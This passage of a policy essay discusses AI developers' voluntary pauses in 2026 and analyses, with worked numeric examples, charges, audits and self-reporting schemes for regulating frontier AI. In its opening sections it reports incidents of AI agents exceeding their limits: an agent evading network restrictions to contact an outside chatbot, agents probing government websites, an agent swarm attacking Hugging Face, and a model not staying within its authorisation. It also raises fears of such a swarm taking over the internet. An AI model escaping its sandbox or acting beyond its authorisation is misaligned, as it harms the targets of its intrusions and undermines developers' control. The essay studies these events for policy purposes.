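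Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the measures the company took after its models committed breaches during badly configured tests. It halted outside tests of the models' hacking abilities and stopped using the riskier kinds of practice task in training for several weeks. It left most other training unchanged.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In late September it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American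 government websites during the summer. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

News came days later that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

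### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei argued that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

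Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, leaving any actual limit until its rivals would accept one too. The second step might be legally difficult without government support. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

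OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call and matched the promise on evaluators. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding those abilities would protect outsiders from misuse but would not change the compute used for training. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing a possible sale of shares at the time and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, and investors in both would expect growth.

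Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. The launch did not break Amodei's promise, but it shows how little the promise restricted.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but is voluntary and has no legal force. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei said the accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. Neither the accord nor the evaluators reduce compute use by themselves.

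### Conscience, law, liability or self-interest

Outsiders cannot observe the companies' motives, and several probably applied at once. The table gives the explanation that best fits the timing and content of each case.

| What developers did | For how long | Most plausible reason | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspended some training in August | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | To regain control of its own systems, with liability also a concern | Probably a delay |
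| Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | To regain control of its own systems, with liability also a concern | A delay to part of its work |
| OpenAI paused its most capable models in September | Until it had better safeguards | To regain control of its own systems, while under official investigation | A delay of unknown length |
| OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No replacement date announced with the news | The model was unsafe to sell | Less use by customers, but the training was already done |
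| Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for outside evaluators | Ongoing | Conscience or reputation | None by itself |
| Six companies signed the accord | Ongoing | Reputation and political pressure | None by itself |

An agent that escapes its test environment can damage the developer's own systems, and business customers will not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so self-interest alone gives developers reason to fix both problems. It explains the promise about outside evaluators less well, since they may find faults that the company would prefer to keep private.

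Legal pressure on developers came mostly from existing law. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies by September, and a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. A new federal limit looked unlikely. Trump rejected a slowdown and insisted that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Developers had little reason to fear the kind of penalty that deters polluters in Segerson and Wu's model.

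A short pause saves little compute. If a developer in the four-developer example stopped all computing for two weeks and never made up the lost time, it would use 9.6 units that year instead of 10. The real pauses covered only some kinds of work, and a company can use the idle chips to serve customers or run other experiments, then catch up on the paused work later.

A delay can still reduce harm if the developer uses the time well. Suppose a careless developer postpones a training run of 10 units of compute and meanwhile learns to cut its harm from 3 per unit to 1. The run then does harm of 10 instead of 30 with the same compute. Amodei makes this case for pacing. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The pauses of August and September lasted weeks, so any such benefit was probably much smaller.

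The case that voluntary restraint was real rests mainly on OpenAI's conduct. It dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra within about a week of Anthropic's launch of a competing model, even though rivalry gave it strong reason to go ahead. It also made the end of its September pause depend on better safeguards rather than a date. A company that cared only about its lead would have chosen a narrower remedy.

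Sceptics can object, largely correctly, that each pause followed a failure at the company that paused. No developer stopped because it foresaw a danger not yet seen in its own systems, or because a rival's agents had gone wrong. The claim that restraint ended because rivals moved has less support. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, before Anthropic's next release on 1 September, and nothing OpenAI published ties the restart to competitors. Anthropic's February policy, in which the company openly says that rivalry weakens restraint, is better evidence of that effect than the pauses are.

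### What a credible threat would need

To apply Segerson and Wu's scheme to AI, a government would need a target for the group, a way to measure whether the group had met it, and a penalty that developers believed it would impose. Embedded evaluators could help measure this if they were allowed to report each company's compute to a body that published only the total. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". But developers can dismiss the evaluators unless a law prevents it.

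The group would also leave out important rivals. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If Chinese developers stayed outside and gained customers whenever American ones cut back, American developers would have to make larger cuts to meet a worldwide target, and holding them to a domestic target would require a stronger threat.

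In November Amodei asked for legislation that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement and regulate the pace of progress at the frontier, though he called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. A company that already intends to hold back has a commercial reason to want such a law, because it would restrain rivals that could otherwise profit from its caution. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. If Congress leaves the states free to act, California or New York could threaten a mandatory limit even while the president refuses one, but a developer might then move its training elsewhere.

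## Can developers be given a reason to reveal their own contribution?

Even a legal limit on progress at the frontier would need figures that developers mostly keep to themselves. A government can try to get those figures with a presumptive charge, under which every developer pays as if it were among the most harmful, and any developer that proves otherwise pays less. This gives careful developers a strong reason to disclose their figures, sometimes stronger than is good for society. The method could work for compute, which inspectors can count. It is much harder to use for harm per unit of compute, which the audits that became law in 2026 do not try to measure.

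### A default with money behind it

A presumptive charge gives careful developers a strong reason to leave it, unlike a default that relies on inertia. In the four-developer example, the presumptive rate would be 3 per unit, the right rate for the two careless developers. The table shows what a careful developer gains by proving that its harm is only 1 per unit.

| One careful developer | Without proof, charged 3 per unit | With proof, charged 1 per unit | Change |
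|---|---|---|---|
| Units used | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Private benefit | 45.5 | 49.5 | +4 |
| Charge paid | 21 | 9 | −12 |
| What the developer keeps | 24.5 | 40.5 | +16 |
| Harm to others | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Benefit minus harm | 38.5 | 40.5 | +2 |

The developer gains 16, but society gains only 2, because most of the developer's gain is tax that the state no longer receives. A proof that costs between 2 and 16 is therefore worth buying for the developer, even though the purchase leaves society worse off. If each proof cost 10, both careful developers would buy one, and welfare would be 110, lower than the 120 without regulation. The students who bought an exempted technology to escape penalties for other people's pollution wasted money in a similar way.

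The presumptive rate need not be exact if developers can prove their true rates. At a presumptive rate of 5, a careless developer would gain 12 by proving that its harm was 3, but at a rate of 2 it would say nothing and pay too little. Setting the rate too high is therefore safer than setting it too low, as long as proof is cheap.

### How careful developers expose the others

In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023) designed a scheme for a government that knows the total harm but not who causes it. Firms that prove their rate of harm pay for their own harm, and the rest pay the average rate among firms that haven't proved theirs.

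In the example, all four developers start by paying the average rate of 2 per unit and use 8 units each. A careful developer keeps 32 at that rate and would keep 40.5 after proving a rate of 1, so it comes forward if proof costs less than 8.5. The government then subtracts that developer's harm of 8 from the total of 64, leaving 56 from the other three developers' 24 units, so their rate rises to 2.33. Proof is now worth 11.1 to the other careful developer. If it also comes forward, the two careless developers pay 3 per unit, and the government has learned their rate although neither revealed anything.

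Economists call this process unravelling. It never starts if, say, proof costs 9 and the first developer has only 8.5 to gain. It can also stop early, which still brings part of the benefit. According to Cicala and colleagues, the share of the possible gain achieved, before subtracting the cost of proof, equals the variance of the rates firms pay divided by the variance of their true rates. In the example, that share is a third after one proof.

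The European Union's border charge on carbon is a precedent for this method. It lets foreign firms certify their emissions and charges the rest at a high default rate. A government could make a similar offer to foreign AI developers, whom it cannot inspect without their consent. But firms that don't certify can sell elsewhere. In a simulation of Brazilian steel exports, Cicala and colleagues estimated that a well-designed scheme would achieve nearly three-quarters of the gain from a global carbon tax. If any firm could join, the scheme did slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff, because dirtier mills expanded to supply the customers that cleaner ones had left.

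### When proof is worth its cost

Cicala and colleagues propose a certification fee to correct the excessive demand for proof. The best fee equals the tax that the last firm to certify would save if its output stayed the same. In the example, that is 2 on each of 7 units, or 14. After the fee, a careful developer gains 2 from proof, as much as society does, and buys it only if it costs less than that. Gonzalez (2011), in *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements*, also found that firms' decisions to certify can go against the public interest.

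Even with the right fee, a uniform tax may be better. A tax of 2 on everyone yields welfare of 128 without any proof. Two proofs raise this to 130, so they are worthwhile only if each costs less than 1.

The case for proof is much stronger if proof leads developers to become safer. Suppose again that a careless developer can cut its harm from 3 to 1 per unit by spending 1 per unit on safety work. If it can prove the improvement, it uses 8 units and keeps 32 instead of 24.5. Society gains the same 7.5, because the developer pays for all its harm before and after. A fee of 14 would now be a mistake, because no careless developer would pay it to gain 7.5.

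Cicala and colleagues' estimates for methane show how large this effect can be. In the Permian oil and gas basin of Texas and New Mexico, a tax on output based on average emissions would cut methane by about 4%. A tax on each site's actual emissions would cut it by 80%, because operators would repair leaks and production would move away from the dirtiest sites. These are simulated results for a gas that instruments can measure, and nobody has comparable estimates of how AI developers would respond.

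### How much monitoring is worth paying for

A government that relies on developers' reports has to check some of them. Stranlund, Chávez and Villena (2009), in *The optimal pricing of pollution when enforcement is costly*, modelled firms that pay a tax on the emissions they report and a fine on any unreported emissions that inspectors find. A firm reports honestly if the tax is no higher than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a tax of 3 per unit of compute and a fine of 30 per hidden unit, a one-in-ten chance of being caught is enough.

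Suppose the regulator can afford only a one-in-twenty chance of catching a hidden unit. Hiding a unit then costs a careless developer 1.5 on average, which is less than the tax, so it reports nothing and uses 8.5 units. If the regulator lowered the tax to 1.5, the developer would still use 8.5 units but would report them honestly, and the state would not have to pay to prove violations and collect fines. A tax should therefore be no higher than the regulator can enforce.

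Enforcement costs also lower the best tax rate. Suppose that catching a careless developer with certainty would cost 15, and that a lower chance of catching it would cost proportionally less. The best tax is then 3 − 15 ÷ 30, or 2.5, because any further deterrence would cost more than the harm it prevented. If certainty cost 45, the best tax would be 1.5. The developer would keep 8 more at the lower rate, so it would have a reason to make itself hard to inspect. Stranlund and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

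A presumptive charge gives developers a reason to reveal their compute use, because a developer that inspectors cannot check pays the highest rate. *Regulating Pollution with Endogenous Monitoring* proposes a similar tax that depends on whether a polluter has installed a monitoring device. A developer could qualify for the lower rate by giving inspectors its cloud invoices and data-centre records. But the scheme should cover all of a developer's sites. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that local governments in China focused on the areas around automated air monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away.

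Under a collective charge, extra monitoring mainly makes the bills fairer. If the regulator could measure the careful pair's harm separately from the careless pair's, careful developers would no longer pay for the excess harm of careless ones. Developers would not change how much compute they use, since each already pays the full cost of any harm it adds.

Fines have to be large for any of this to work. Under Illinois Senate Bill 315, a large developer that breaks the state's new AI safety law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a $3 million fine would deter it from evading a tax only when it stood to save less than $300,000. Illinois did not design these penalties to enforce a tax, and a state that wanted to enforce one would need a fine that grew with the amount hidden.

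### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A regulator can also spend less on investigation by fining developers less if they confess. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose the fine for an intrusion by a developer's agents is 30, and investigators trace one intrusion in ten. The developer expects to pay 3 per intrusion. If it can report the intrusion and pay slightly less than 3, it will do so, and it still has almost as much reason to prevent intrusions. The victim also learns of the breach at once. If confessing cost only 1, developers would report just as readily but take less care.

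This deal works only for incidents that the developer has noticed. A developer that never looks for intrusions also expects to pay 3 for each, so searching its records would save it almost nothing and may be expensive. The regulator could raise the fine to 40 for intrusions that a reasonable search would have found. Finding and reporting one would then save the developer about 1.

Self-reporting suits intrusions better than continuing risks. An intrusion leaves evidence that may surface later, so a developer that doesn't report it risks being found out. A developer that privately thinks its safety testing is too short may never face such evidence.

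### Who pays the auditor

Developers can use independent auditors to prove their claims, but an auditor that depends on a developer for its income may say what the developer wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants told the researchers that they could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

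The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers chose the auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the existing system. Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

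Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The reform cut false passes by 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from incentives rather than from hiring better people.

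Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying for a good report, and rechecks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

Tying a charge to an AI audit would make this problem worse. In the example, a careless developer gains 16 from a false certificate, so it could afford to pay an auditor well for one. If each careless developer had a 30% chance of passing as careful, the expected welfare loss would be 1.2, more than half of the welfare gain of 2 from using individual taxes instead of a uniform one. If better incentives cut that chance to 6%, the loss would be about 0.2.

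### Illinois's audits and the developers' promises

Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to describe their safety processes to making them show that the processes work as intended.

The auditor is in a similar position to auditors in Gujarat before the reform. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on its findings. These rules forbid an open bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired next year.

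Illinois could fix much of this without a new system. Its law already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. The state could collect auditors' fees the same way, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to recheck a sample of their findings. Random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, where the researchers could draw on dozens of audit firms. Few organisations can audit frontier AI, and according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, they have only about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

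Other proposals focus more on auditors' qualifications than on who pays them. As drafted in 2025, California's Assembly Bill 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct. According to DLA Piper (2026), a congressional discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license audit organisations, but developers would still hire them. Licensed auditors would risk losing their licences, but that risk did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

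The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could avoid one weakness of the Gujarat audits, which plants could prepare for because they knew the dates in advance. But daily contact may also make evaluators less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Evaluators would be easier to trust if someone other than the developer paid them and chose their next assignment.

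### What an auditor could certify

An auditor could certify each developer's compute use from existing records and give the tax authority one annual figure. That figure would be enough to set the developer's compute charge.

Harm per unit is different because no instrument measures it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own standards. A developer that fully follows a weak safety framework could therefore pass, even when one that falls slightly short of a demanding framework fails. A regulator that gave the lower rate to every company that passed would reward developers for promising less.

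When disasters are rare, a record without any is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose the chance of disaster per unit of compute is 3 in 10,000 for a careless developer, as before, and 1 in 10,000 for a careful one. Both developers will go almost every year without a disaster. An auditor would need to see about 10,000 units without a disaster before the chance of a careless developer having such a record fell to 5%. At 10 units a year, that would take 1,000 years.

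An auditor can instead certify things that probably affect the risk, such as whether a developer protects its models from theft or how often its agents exceed their instructions in tests. The regulator could use these findings to place developers in a few broad bands and charge each band a different rate. The rates would still depend on the regulator's judgement of how much each practice reduces expected harm.

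| Source of individual data | What it could establish | What a regulator could charge for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited compute records | Compute used by each developer | Each unit of compute | Compute that the developer leaves out of its records |
| Illinois audits | Whether a developer follows its own framework | Breaches of the framework, through fines | The developer writes the framework and hires the auditor |
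| Embedded evaluators | Compute, safety practices and incidents inside the company | Compute, and perhaps broad bands of harm per unit | The company can limit or end their access |
| Registers and licences | Whether an auditor is qualified | Nothing by themselves | A qualified auditor may still want to please its client |

### Secrecy and security

To check anything important, an auditor needs material that competitors and thieves would also want. Illinois developers must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper says the auditor must in turn follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. These rules protect secrets, but a developer could also use them to slow down an unwelcome inquiry.

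As in California, the developer may black out secrets in what it publishes. The state also receives the redacted copy of the audit report, so it might not see the figures needed to calculate a tax bill. A tax law could require the auditor to send the state only the year's compute and the developer's rate band. That would reveal far less than the evidence behind them, although the evidence would still need protection.

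Some careful developers might refuse to take part even then. If a developer in the example thought an audit would expose secrets worth more than 16, it would rather pay the presumptive rate of 3. It would then use 7 units instead of 9, and the government might wrongly infer from its silence that it was careless.
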